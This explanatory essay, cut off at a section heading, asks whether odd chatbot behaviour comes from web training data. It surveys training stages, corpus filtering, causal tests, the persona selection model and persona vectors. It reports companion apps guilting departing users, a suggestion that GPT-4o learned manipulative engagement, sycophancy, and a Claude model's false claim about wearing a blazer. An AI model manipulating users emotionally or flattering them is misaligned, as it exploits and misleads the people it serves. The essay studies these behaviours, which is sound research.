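# Can odd chatbot behaviour be traced to web training data?

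## How a chatbot acquires its manner, and what tracing it would mean

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These chatbots mostly keep to an even, helpful manner, but some replies fall well outside it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) quotes a companion app's reply to a user who had just said goodbye: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

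People commonly explain such lines by saying that the model absorbed them from the web. When Microsoft's Bing Chat produced declarations of love in February 2023, The Star's *Angry Bing chatbot just mimicking humans, say experts* quoted Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, who thought it was "basically mimicking conversations that it's seen online". That is plausible and may be right for some behaviours. But web text enters at one stage of a longer process, and the other stages could also have produced those words.

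Companion apps give some reason for caution about tracing a chatbot's manner to web data. De Freitas and colleagues sent 1,200 goodbyes to six apps, 200 to each, after only four exchanges. Across five apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pressure or some other emotional tactic, ranging from 13.5% (Chai) to 59% (PolyBuzz). The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none. If the underlying models all learned from roughly the same web, which the audit did not check, the spread from 0 to 59% points to something else that differs between the apps. The researchers suggest that the apps were designed for different purposes, wellness or user retention. Their audit covered only replies, so it cannot show whether the difference comes from training, prompts or something else.

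### From corpus to reply

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes a chatbot's character as the result of a series of design choices, from the selection of training text to the instructions in the finished product.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Developers assemble a corpus, or body of training text, from web pages, books, code and archives, and the model learns to predict the next token in it. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to take the role of an assistant in particular. Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a base model given a question may well produce more questions, because questions in the corpus often follow one another. Pretraining could make a chatbot sound needy if the corpus held so many break-up messages and lonely forum posts that "please don't go" became a likely continuation of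 "I have to go".

Training after pretraining is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict tokens, but on example dialogues where an assistant answers well. If the writers ended every example with "I'm always here, come back soon!", the chatbot would learn to do the same.

The next stage is preference training, in which annotators compare two candidate answers and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. If annotators slightly prefer the warmer of two goodbyes, enough optimisation could turn that preference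 into a clinginess that no annotator would have chosen.

The remaining influences don't change the model. They make up the context, which is everything the model receives as input before it replies. It includes the system prompt, instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that users normally don't see. The instruction "You are a devoted girlfriend who hates being alone" would be enough to produce a needy goodbye. When the chatbot looks something up, the search results are added to the context, and an advice column about clingy partners could affect the answer. The context also includes the conversation so far, and after forty messages of romantic role-play, a pleading farewell is consistent with what came before.

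That last influence can be large. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models puzzles, rejected each answer, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration. The mean score for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a Google model with downloadable weights, rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

Search results also make "it came from the web" ambiguous. A page the chatbot retrieves while answering can shape its reply without having been in the training corpus, and cleaning the corpus would not remove that influence.

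Researchers call the overall character that emerges a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the traits, values, style and other characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. By this definition, a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, provided their values stay the same. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes a persona from the prompt that asks for it, because a model can show little of a trait by default but a great deal of it on request.

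Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. OLMo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data as well as the models. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text and 1.6 billion of post-training text, so post-training supplied about one token in 2,900. The share is closer to one in 130 for OLMo 3. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for the 7-billion-parameter model and 45 billion of post-training for the OLMo 3 family. Despite its small share, post-training can have a big effect on a chatbot's manner, because developers choose its contents for a purpose and apply it last.

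A base model is not a pure sample of the web either. Between pretraining and post-training, the developers of OLMo 3 ran a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that about 1.1 billion of those tokens came from a collection of instruction examples built for SFT. Assistant-like habits in a modern base model therefore may not have come from ordinary web pages.

### Presence, over-representation and causation

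People who trace a behaviour to web data may be claiming that similar text is present in the corpus, that it is over-represented there, or that it causes the behaviour. Each claim needs different evidence, but people often treat evidence that similar text is present as proof that it causes the behaviour.

Presence is the cheapest to establish. It takes a search of the corpus, provided the developer has opened it. The OLMoTrace system of Liu and colleagues finds word-for-word matches between a model's reply and all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about four and a half seconds. A hit means that the phrase was there for the model to learn. With a corpus of that size, it would be surprising if "please don't leave" were missing. The same corpus contains any number of courteous goodbyes, so presence can't explain why the chatbot produced the pleading kind. Liu and colleagues themselves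 warn against reading the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the output. (The lack of a match proves little as well, since a model can put together a needy sentence that nobody ever wrote.)

A claim that training data over-represent something, such as pleading farewells, is incomplete unless it gives a count and names a baseline. One baseline is how people speak, which would mean checking whether pleading farewells make up a larger share of the corpus than of recorded human conversation. Another is what developers want, for which the evidence would be a written specification or a set of approved replies. The two baselines can give different results, because a corpus could match human speech exactly and still contain far too much pleading for a banking assistant.

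The result of a count also depends on which training stage the researcher examines. Šekrst counted how often the standard sentence in which a chatbot denies being conscious appears in two pretraining corpora and two post-training datasets. The denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but frequent in the small set of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dialogues. The behaviour also changed during post-training. SFT made first-person talk as an AI the default, and preference training then suppressed the remaining claims to be conscious. Pooling all the training text would have made the denial look negligible. This is good evidence of where the denial entered, and better than most claims to have traced a behaviour can offer, though it rests on counts and timing. Repeating the fine-tuning without the denials would directly test whether they cause the behaviour.

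The causal claim is that the behaviour would weaken or vanish if the suspect text were removed from the training data. Let r(C) be the share of needy replies from a chatbot trained on corpus C, and let S be the suspect text, say all forum posts. The claim holds if r(C) − r(C without S) is clearly above zero, with post-training, prompts and test conversations held the same. A fair test also trains a chatbot on a copy of the corpus with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed. Without that control, researchers could mistake a general loss of fluency for the loss of a habit.

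Minder and colleagues used part of this design. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. In one version, they excluded documents that a classifier had rated harmful, 5.5% of the total, from the training objective, but kept them in place so that every model went through matching batches. All versions then received identical post-training. They studied values and safety, not clinginess, but the same method would work for tone.

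Changing the training text and measuring the effect is the only real way to trace a behaviour to that text, because the behaviour can be present and over-represented there even when its cause lies elsewhere. Suppose the corpus is full of pleading goodbyes, and the companion app's system prompt also tells the model to keep users talking. Searching the corpus and counting examples would both seem to confirm the web explanation. Changing the text while leaving the prompt alone would show how much the text contributed. Both may contribute, with the corpus supplying the wording and the prompt triggering its use, in which case removing either would reduce the behaviour. A useful causal trace therefore reports the size of the change and doesn't have to identify a single cause.

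Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that the usual standard for measuring influence is to remove examples and retrain the model, which is computationally intractable for full-scale pretraining. Researchers instead use data attribution methods to estimate which training texts are responsible for an output. Chang and colleagues built one for an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 160 billion tokens. They checked it by giving the finished model one extra training step on a retrieved passage and measuring how much more probable the target answer became, so they tested the effect of adding text rather than removing it.

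In their experiments, an ordinary keyword search was better than the attribution method at finding passages that stated a given fact, but worse at finding passages that shifted the model's prediction. Many of the passages that shifted the prediction didn't state the fact and instead reinforced expectations about names or types of relation. The experiments concerned facts, so extending this to manners is a guess. If it carries over, the texts that push a chatbot towards clinginess may include a good deal of writing that contains no pleading.

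Comparing training stages takes less work and can at least narrow the search. Soligo and colleagues took the openings of distressed Gemma replies, had another model paraphrase them to remove Gemma's style, and had six models continue them: the base and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen (from Alibaba) and OLMo. From neutral openings, 6% of the finished Gemma's continuations showed strong frustration, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for the finished Qwen and OLMo. The three base models behaved broadly alike across the tests, so the difference between the families seems to come from post-training. However, the base models also produced some frustration, and pretraining presumably supplied the raw material.

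The same researchers then cut Gemma's rate of high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3% with DPO on 280 preference pairs. This is weak evidence about where the habit came from, because training at one stage can suppress a habit the model acquired at another.

### Kinds of odd behaviour

"Odd" behaviour covers several things that may have largely different causes. Tone is the general register of a reply, which may be too chummy, too curt or too flattering. Hostility means insults, threats or an apparent wish to do harm. A chatbot can be rude without being hostile, and there is some evidence that training affects the two differently. Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly adding such a vector brought out its trait in OLMo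 3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced the effect only for impoliteness, which the researchers attribute to the polite register of the example dialogues. The effects for "evil" and for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) fell only during direct preference optimisation (DPO). This measures how easily an experimenter can induce a trait, which may differ from how often users encounter it. Still, the result is a reason not to expect one explanation for both rudeness and hostility.

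Verbal tics are words or images that a chatbot repeats whatever the subject. One example is ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, which OpenAI attributed to its "Nerdy" personality setting, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). Tics are the easiest kind of odd behaviour to count because searching for the word is enough, whereas deciding whether a chatbot's goodbye is manipulative requires human coders or a second model as judge.

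A chatbot's false claims about itself are a matter of content, since it may describe a childhood or a commute in an ordinary tone. When Šekrst asked a finished assistant model to write its own diary, it described a typical human day, but when asked to write as a fictional AI, the same model produced AI-style entries in 12 of 25 cases. Leaving out the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, did more to return the models to base-model behaviour than any rewording of the questions. These models had 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the far larger ones behind commercial chatbots.

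Emotional appeals include displays of distress as well as the companion apps' pleas. In 2025 Google's Gemini repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times after failing to fix a coding bug, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*. In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah later tried several ways to provoke similar outbursts in Gemma 4, without success. That fits a cause in the training of particular models better than one in web text at large, though Google may also have changed the corpus between generations.

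The Gemini reply also shows that one message can contain two problems. A Google product lead called it an "infinite looping bug", which would explain the 86 repetitions but not why Gemini repeated that particular sentence.

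## What web training corpora contain and how they are skewed

The web explanation assumes that forum and social-media text makes up a good part of chatbots' training data. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of crawled web pages by type and found that comment sections and forums made up about 9%. In 2022, text of this kind made up about half of the training mixture for two of Google's models. The share varies this much because developers choose which sources to include, how to filter them and how often to repeat them.

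### Reddit links and public dialogue

WebText, the corpus for GPT-2, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The common claim that OpenAI trained its early models on Reddit is therefore wrong if it means Reddit's own posts. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), OpenAI gathered outbound links posted up to December 2017 that had received at least 3 karma (Reddit's score of votes for and against), treating the score as a sign that people found the page interesting or useful. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* says OpenAI needed around 40 GB of text and left out Wikipedia, which it already had as a separate dataset. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* gives the number of pages only as "millions of webpages". Some of those pages may have been forum threads, but Reddit mainly influenced WebText through the links its users chose to post and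 upvote.

GPT-3's training data included WebText2, an extended version of WebText, and four other datasets. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists the other four as a filtered part of Common Crawl (a public archive of crawled web pages), two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. None of these is a social-media dataset, though Common Crawl includes forum pages.

Google's dialogue model LaMDA was trained largely on online conversations, so it fits the popular story much better. Its corpus held 1.12 billion dialogues with 13.39 billion utterances, about twelve per dialogue. *LaMDA* (2022) gives "dialogs data from public forums" as 50% of the training mixture. Another 12.5% came from programming sites, including question-and-answer sites, so the conversational share was probably somewhat above half. The developers chose this mixture to improve the model's dialogue. Social-media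 conversations also made up 50% of the data for PaLM, a larger and more general Google model, according to its paper from the same year.

Meta's first LLaMA model drew 67% of its training examples from Common Crawl and 15% from C4, a cleaned version of the same archive, according to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). The only source of conversation listed by name was the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, at 2%. Stack Exchange makes up 3.3% of one mixture in *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), a study of how to combine open datasets. Any other forum text in these corpora came from the crawled web pages, and the tables don't count it separately.

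### How much a source weighs in training

The number of tokens in a source can be a poor guide to its influence, because developers repeat some sources and use only part of others. One reading of a source from start to finish is a pass, or epoch. If source i has t_i tokens and the model makes p_i passes over it, its effective weight is

w_i = (t_i × p_i) / (sum of t_j × p_j over all sources j).

This is the share of training tokens that come from the source. The published token counts and passes for GPT-3 give the following:

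| Dataset | Tokens (billion) | Share of all tokens | Passes | Tokens seen in training (billion) | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82.2% | 0.44 | 180.4 | 61.7% |
| WebText2 | 19 | 3.8% | 2.9 | 55.1 | 18.9% |
| Books1 | 12 | 2.4% | 1.9 | 22.8 | 7.8% |
| Books2 | 55 | 11.0% | 0.43 | 23.7 | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3.4 | 10.2 | 3.5% |

WebText2, the set of pages that Reddit users had picked out, made up less than 4% of the collected text but nearly a fifth of the text used in training. The model trained on the average WebText2 token 6.6 times as often as on the average Common Crawl token.

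OpenAI's table gives WebText2 a weight of 22%. At that weight, training on 300 billion tokens would take about 3.5 passes through WebText2, but the stated figure is 2.9. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The weights may have been sampling settings, and the passes actual counts. *NeoMME* (2026), which describes a multilingual model trained on 58 datasets, warns that its listed weights are sampling settings, applied before the software packs documents together, and not observed shares of tokens. On either figure, WebText2's share of the training was five or six times its share of the available data.

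Repetition changes each source's share of the training data only when some sources are repeated more than others. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on one pass over the corpus and its 32-billion-parameter model on about 1.5. The proportions were therefore roughly the same for both. For OLMo 3, the developers used the code about three times and only part of the web pages, which raised code from 1.5% of the tokens they had collected to 6.9% of those they trained on.

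### Conversation in current corpora

Current open corpora consist mostly of crawled pages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) attributes over 95% of about 3.9 trillion tokens to web data. In *Olmo 3* the web share is 76.1%, and academic PDFs, code, mathematical texts and Wikipedia supply the rest. The breakdown has no separate entry for forums or social media. Common Crawl is the only source for FineWeb, another open corpus, which *Context-aware Biases for Length Extrapolation* (2025) describes as 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots.

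Wettig and colleagues built a tool, WebOrganizer, to categorise the pages in such a crawl. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, where the format covers a page's style, purpose and venue. A large language model labelled 80,000 sample pages. The researchers trained a much smaller model, first on rougher labels and then on the labels for these pages, and used it to label the whole 200-billion-token corpus, which they had already cleaned of obvious junk and duplicates.

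Personal blogs were the largest format, at 22.9% of the corpus. Product pages made up 11.5% and news articles 9.0%. Comment sections and discussion forums, including sites like Reddit, made up 8.3%, and question-and-answer forums such as Quora 0.8%. Adding user reviews (1.9%) and transcripts of speech (2.5%) to these two categories would give 13.5%, though reviews are barely conversational. By topic, 4.8% of the corpus was about social life, meaning family, friends, relationships and community.

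These figures are somewhat rough. Each page gets a single label, so a news article with two hundred angry comments under it may count as news. The small model's labels matched the large model's on 91.8% of the pages where the large model was confident of the format, and on 80.5% in the worst category. The researchers also merged comment sections with forums because the models could not reliably tell them apart, so the study has no separate figure for forums or for Reddit.

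The format shares for OLMo 3 are unknown because its developers used WebOrganizer to sort their web pages by topic but not by format. If their pages resembled those of Wettig and colleagues, forums and comments would make up about 7% of the pretraining mixture (9.1% of the 76.1% that comes from web pages).

OLMo 3 has one labelled Reddit source, in its midtraining stage. The developers selected subreddits on academic subjects and used GPT-4o mini to rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9 billion tokens, or 5.9% of that stage. The rewriting would have removed most of Reddit's usual style, so the 5.9% share is a poor guide to how much of that style the model picked up there.

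Many developers publish much less, including some who release their models for download. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) collected the public information about training data for several model families. For Llama 3, Meta gave only the shares of four broad categories: about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Forum posts could be in any of these categories. The developers of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 gave total token counts but no proportions. OpenAI published a full table for GPT-3 but none for GPT-4.

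Outsiders can sometimes work out part of the undisclosed mix of data behind a model. A tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of symbols, so the order of the merges reflects the text it was built from. *Data Mixture Inference* uses that order to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text. It estimates that the text behind the tokens Meta added to an existing vocabulary for Llama 3 was 48.5% non-English and 30.2% code. For the first LLaMA, the method agreed with Meta's account of the languages but gave a very different mix of sources. This doesn't prove Meta's published figures wrong, because a company may build its tokenizer from different text than it trains the model on. The method is also better at distinguishing languages, such as French and Python, than types of prose, such as forum posts and blog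 posts.

Reddit also announced agreements to license its data to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI in May 2024. Both agreements give access to its API, which delivers posts as people write them, so Reddit text probably reaches both companies' products. But Reddit didn't say in the announcements how many tokens would be used for pretraining, and a live feed is also useful for search results. The agreements are therefore weak evidence that Reddit text in a training corpus shaped a model's manner.

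### How the mixture becomes skewed

The web is an uneven record of how people talk even before anyone collects it, because a minority of users write most of the posts. In 2006 the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen popularised the rule of thumb that 90% of an online community only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% produce most of the content. The real split varies from site to site, and published training mixtures can't be checked against it because they count tokens and documents, not authors. Counting in tokens also gives extra weight to people who write at length. If the rule is even roughly right, the "forum manner" a model could learn is that of habitual posters.

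WebText reflects the same unequal participation in voting. A net score of 3 on Reddit was enough to admit a linked page, and the many people who read the links without voting had no influence on the selection. WebText's successor supplied about a fifth of GPT-3's training tokens.

Sites also contribute unequal numbers of documents. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, about 18,500 site names had more than a thousand documents each, while 14.7 million had fewer. A habit of speech from one very large site can therefore be common in a corpus even if it is rare across the web.

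Crawlers add a second skew, because they can collect only what sites leave open. The Allen Institute's crawler for PDFs obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site states what crawlers may fetch, and doesn't bypass paywalls. WebOrganizer's format category for incomplete pages, which includes those cut off by a paywall or login, held 0.9% of tokens. That figure can't include sites the crawler never entered, so it is a poor measure of how much is missing. The OLMo 3 developers also skewed the data by language, keeping only English documents from the crawl.

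Most of what people say to friends and partners never reaches a public web page, and this is probably the most important omission for a chatbot's manner. A corpus with 9% forum text probably has too little conversation compared with everyday speech, and much of what it has is between strangers writing in public. A tearful message to a partner is likely to appear only if someone posted it for advice or made it up for a story. Needy lines in the corpus may therefore come from fiction about as often as from forums.

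Filters are the third source of skew. The OLMo 3 developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and removed 84.6% of them using simple rules. The removed documents included spam, pages from a list of adult sites, non-English text, and documents that were too short, too long or too full of symbols. A minimum length could well remove brief exchanges while keeping long arguments, but the developers report no figures by format.

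After that, developers usually apply a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. Wettig and colleagues compared two popular ones by taking the best-scoring 30 billion tokens from the same 200 billion. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext looks for text that resembles a reference set consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4, with some answers from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Their effects on some of the formats were:

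| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext both select for "quality", but FineWeb-Edu roughly halved the share of comments while DCLM-fasttext raised it by half. Counting both kinds of forum, the share is 5.6% after FineWeb-Edu and 15.0% after DCLM-fasttext. Knowing that a corpus was "filtered for quality" is therefore almost no help in estimating how much forum text is left. DCLM-fasttext still discarded most comments, cutting them from about 16.6 billion tokens to 3.7 billion, but their share rose because other formats shrank faster.

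According to *OLMo-Detect*, OLMo 2's web pages are the top 10% as ranked by a DCLM-style classifier. OLMo 3 uses a similar classifier, with two more sets of chatbot dialogues among its examples of good text. If it had the same effect as DCLM-fasttext, the forum share of OLMo 3's pretraining mixture would be closer to 11% than 7%. Filtering this way also skews the web text these models learn from towards pages that resemble an assistant's answers, even if people wrote them.

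The OLMo 3 developers then adjusted the mix of topics. They trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, tested them on questions, mathematics and code, and fitted a formula to predict the scores from the mixture. The mixture they chose greatly increased the share of science and software pages. They didn't optimise for tone, so any effect on it was unintended.

Toxicity filters could also change the mix, most obviously by removing abuse. A filter like the harm classifier that Minder and colleagues used would probably remove little needy text, since "please don't go" isn't offensive. Quality filters can remove some of the same material by accident. Adult pages fell from 1.1% of the corpus to almost nothing under FineWeb-Edu, but rose to 1.3% under DCLM-fasttext.

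Duplication is the fourth skew. Popular text gets copied, and crawlers visit the same page repeatedly. In the OLMo 3 data, exact copies made up 67% of the documents that had passed the first filtering rules, and near-copies made up 23% of the remainder. The developers removed both. They also cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (about 80 words), which reduced the text by another 14%. Without these steps, a widely copied page would appear many times in the training data. The steps don't remove short catchphrases, so a five-word stock reply can still appear in a million otherwise different threads.

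Splitting up forum threads can duplicate text in a corpus. Forum discussions branch as people reply, and *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes splitting them into sub-conversations for the corpus. If each branch keeps the opening post, a post with fifty branches of replies appears fifty times.

After removing duplicates, the OLMo 3 developers deliberately repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. In their example, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. If every page in between appeared once, the top 5% would supply 39% of the training text. The true figure is lower because the number of repeats rises more gradually with score. Even so, how often a page appears in training now depends largely on a classifier's score rather than the page's popularity.

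### What composition alone cannot show

A format label shows where people wrote something but very little about how they wrote it. The label "comment section" covers a feud, a knitting group and a bereavement forum. To find out whether pleading goodbyes are common, someone would have to search for them in every format, including fiction and blogs.

Two corpora with the same mix of topics and formats can still produce different models. Wettig and colleagues tested this with 1-billion-parameter models. They matched the topic and format shares that each quality filter produced, but filled them with randomly chosen pages. Matching the shares recovered 84% of the filter's average gain across nine tests for FineWeb-Edu and 35% for DCLM-fasttext, so most of the DCLM-fasttext filter's benefit came from which pages it chose within each category. The tests measured knowledge and reasoning, but tone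 could easily depend on the choice of pages too. For example, a filter might keep only the patient explanations from a forum without changing the forum's share of the corpus.

The effect of a source need not be proportional to its weight either. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed datasets of under a billion tokens into very large ones, using models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. As the title indicates, what a model learns from the smaller dataset can change abruptly with the mixture. That result concerns knowledge and may not apply to manners. If it does, forum text at 9% of a corpus could have a strong effect on a chatbot's tone or almost none, and halving the share might not halve the effect.

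## How a model learns personas from text

A language model continues the text it is given rather than reproducing the average of its corpus, so the composition of the corpus doesn't fully determine how a chatbot will sound. Given the opening of a physics textbook, a base model continues the textbook, even if forums supplied 9% of its training text. To do this, it has to infer from the words so far what kind of document it is continuing and, where people are talking, what kind of person is talking.

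### Why prediction rewards inferring the speaker

At each point in pretraining, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. If s stands for a kind of speaker, the best available prediction is

p(next token | text so far) = sum over s of p(s | text so far) × p(next token | s, text so far).

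The first factor is how likely each kind of speaker is, given the text so far, and the second is how that speaker would continue the text.

Some invented numbers show what the model gains by getting the first factor right. Suppose half the people in a break-up thread are pleading and half are curt. At a certain point in a message, the next word is "please" 40% of the time for the pleaders and 2% of the time for the curt ones. A model that can't tell them apart does best by always giving "please" a probability of 21%, and its average penalty for predicting whether "please" comes next is 0.74 bits. A model that has recognised the kind of speaker from earlier words averages 0.56 bits, a quarter less. Recognising the speaker lowers the penalty at many other words too, and training pushes the network towards anything that lowers it.

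Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a forum thread requires simulating the participants' goals and personalities as well as their writing styles. They also give an example from fiction. A base model at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, was given the start of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation has to fit what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

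Most writers in a web corpus appear only briefly, so a model would gain little from memorising individuals. Traits that recur across many writers, such as impatience or warmth, are more useful because the model can combine them to predict what a new writer will say. This is presumably how pretraining produces reusable personas. However, the training objective only implies that such personas would be useful, and Minder and colleagues describe the idea that models learn to simulate personas as a hypothesis.

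If the hypothesis is right, the share of needy text in a corpus is a poor predictor of how often a chatbot will sound needy, because a model can learn a rare manner well and use it only in contexts where it fits. The share should matter most when the context gives few clues about the speaker, since the model then relies mostly on how common each kind of speaker is.

### The persona selection model

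Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model is an account of what post-training does with this stock. Pretraining leaves the model with a probability distribution over personas, including many candidates for "the Assistant", the character whose lines the chatbot supplies. Each post-training example then counts as evidence about that character. If the example pairs a user's message x with a reply y, the update has the form of Bayes' rule:

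P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona).

Personas that would probably have given that reply become more likely, and the others less so. Suppose the examples all end "I'm always here, come back soon!" A cheerful receptionist might write that, but so might a lonely friend or a clingy partner. Training on the line would make all three more likely, and the finished chatbot might then plead with a departing user even though no example contained any pleading. (Nobody seems to have tested this particular case.)

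The result is still a distribution over personas, so the system prompt and conversation can shift the chatbot towards a different one. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, that the model never drops the role, or that post-training can't teach anything new. For example, no persona in the corpus knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it in post-training.

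The idea predates its name. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the model that produces text from the characters who appear in it, in an essay called "Simulators". Marks and colleagues cite the essay among several forerunners and don't claim the idea is original. They add an explicit description of post-training as evidence about one character, and survey experiments that bear on it.

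Some of the evidence is behavioural. One Claude model managing a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order in person and described the blazer and tie it was wearing. It is hard to see why a developer would reward that, but the training text includes many people who wear blazers. Claude models also express distress after repeated harmful requests, and the Anthropic researchers who cite this behaviour know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage it. They are well informed, but their statement is testimony rather than a test. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, also acknowledges that the company trains Claude to talk conversationally and respond warmly, so some of its human-like manner is deliberate.

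Evidence from inside the networks is stronger. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the finished chatbot, which suggests that post-training leaves most of the features in place. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the finished model. Features that respond to sarcasm or flattery in human writing also make the chatbot sarcastic or flattering when researchers turn them up. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be skewed, because features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later.

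*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion. Simple classifiers that read a model's activations detected emotional content equally well in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Post-training rearranged how the models represented emotion but didn't create the representation. The result doesn't show how often either version would express distress unprompted.

An experiment described by Marks and colleagues shows that post-training changes more than the choice of character. The researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two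 outcomes about equal probability. Pure prediction would not explain why the user's coin lands on the side the Assistant would prefer. In *Clement Dumas's Shortform*, Dumas mentions one interpretation, which is that the persona steers the text even outside its own turn.

A commenter on *The persona selection model* raised another difficulty, concerning ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4o. The commenter thought that some of its "parasitic" interactions with users probably had no counterpart in the corpus, and that the model had learned in post-training how to keep people engaged. Marks and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce something like this. If developers reward engagement, the model could learn to switch personas until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the personas has that aim. Each sentence would resemble something from the web, but the reward would explain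 why the chatbot kept producing such sentences.

Another commenter expected heavier reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant until it no longer resembled anyone in the corpus. Marks and colleagues accept that longer post-training could weaken their account. They have the impression that the account predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they give no measurement.

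A third objection was that chatbots' resemblance to humans is, alone, weak evidence for personas, because any system that works with human text and is useful in conversation would show some human-like behaviour. I would add that even if the persona account is correct, it gives the web explanation only limited support. If every persona starts from the corpus, then the polite replies came from the web as much as the needy ones did, and we still need to explain why the needy persona was selected.

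### Persona vectors

To test whether a model really holds such traits, researchers need a way to find them in its activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced the persona-vector method for finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, adapted it for base models, which don't reliably follow instructions.

The researchers first write pairs of contrasting prompts. For the trait "evil", one prompt describes a man named Alex who wants to cause harm, and the other describes him as wanting to help. Each prompt then gives a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and the model completes the text. A second model scores every completion from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that score too low on either.

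They then record the activations at one layer of the network while the model produces the remaining completions. For each token, these activations are a long list of numbers that later layers use and add to. Averaging them over the tokens and completions gives one mean for each side, and the persona vector is the difference:

v = mean activation (trait) − mean activation (opposite).

The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets share, such as English grammar and the subject of wallets, and leaves what distinguishes a malicious Alex from a kind one.

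To steer the model, the researchers add a scaled copy of the vector to the activations h at that layer while the model writes:

h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖.

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector and μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. The coefficient c gives the size of the push as a fraction of that typical length, so pushes can be compared between models. If the push makes the trait stronger in neutral situations, the direction can cause the behaviour, but it may not be responsible every time the trait appears in ordinary use. Researchers also use persona vectors to screen training data and to prevent unwanted changes during fine-tuning.

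### When traits form in OLMo 3

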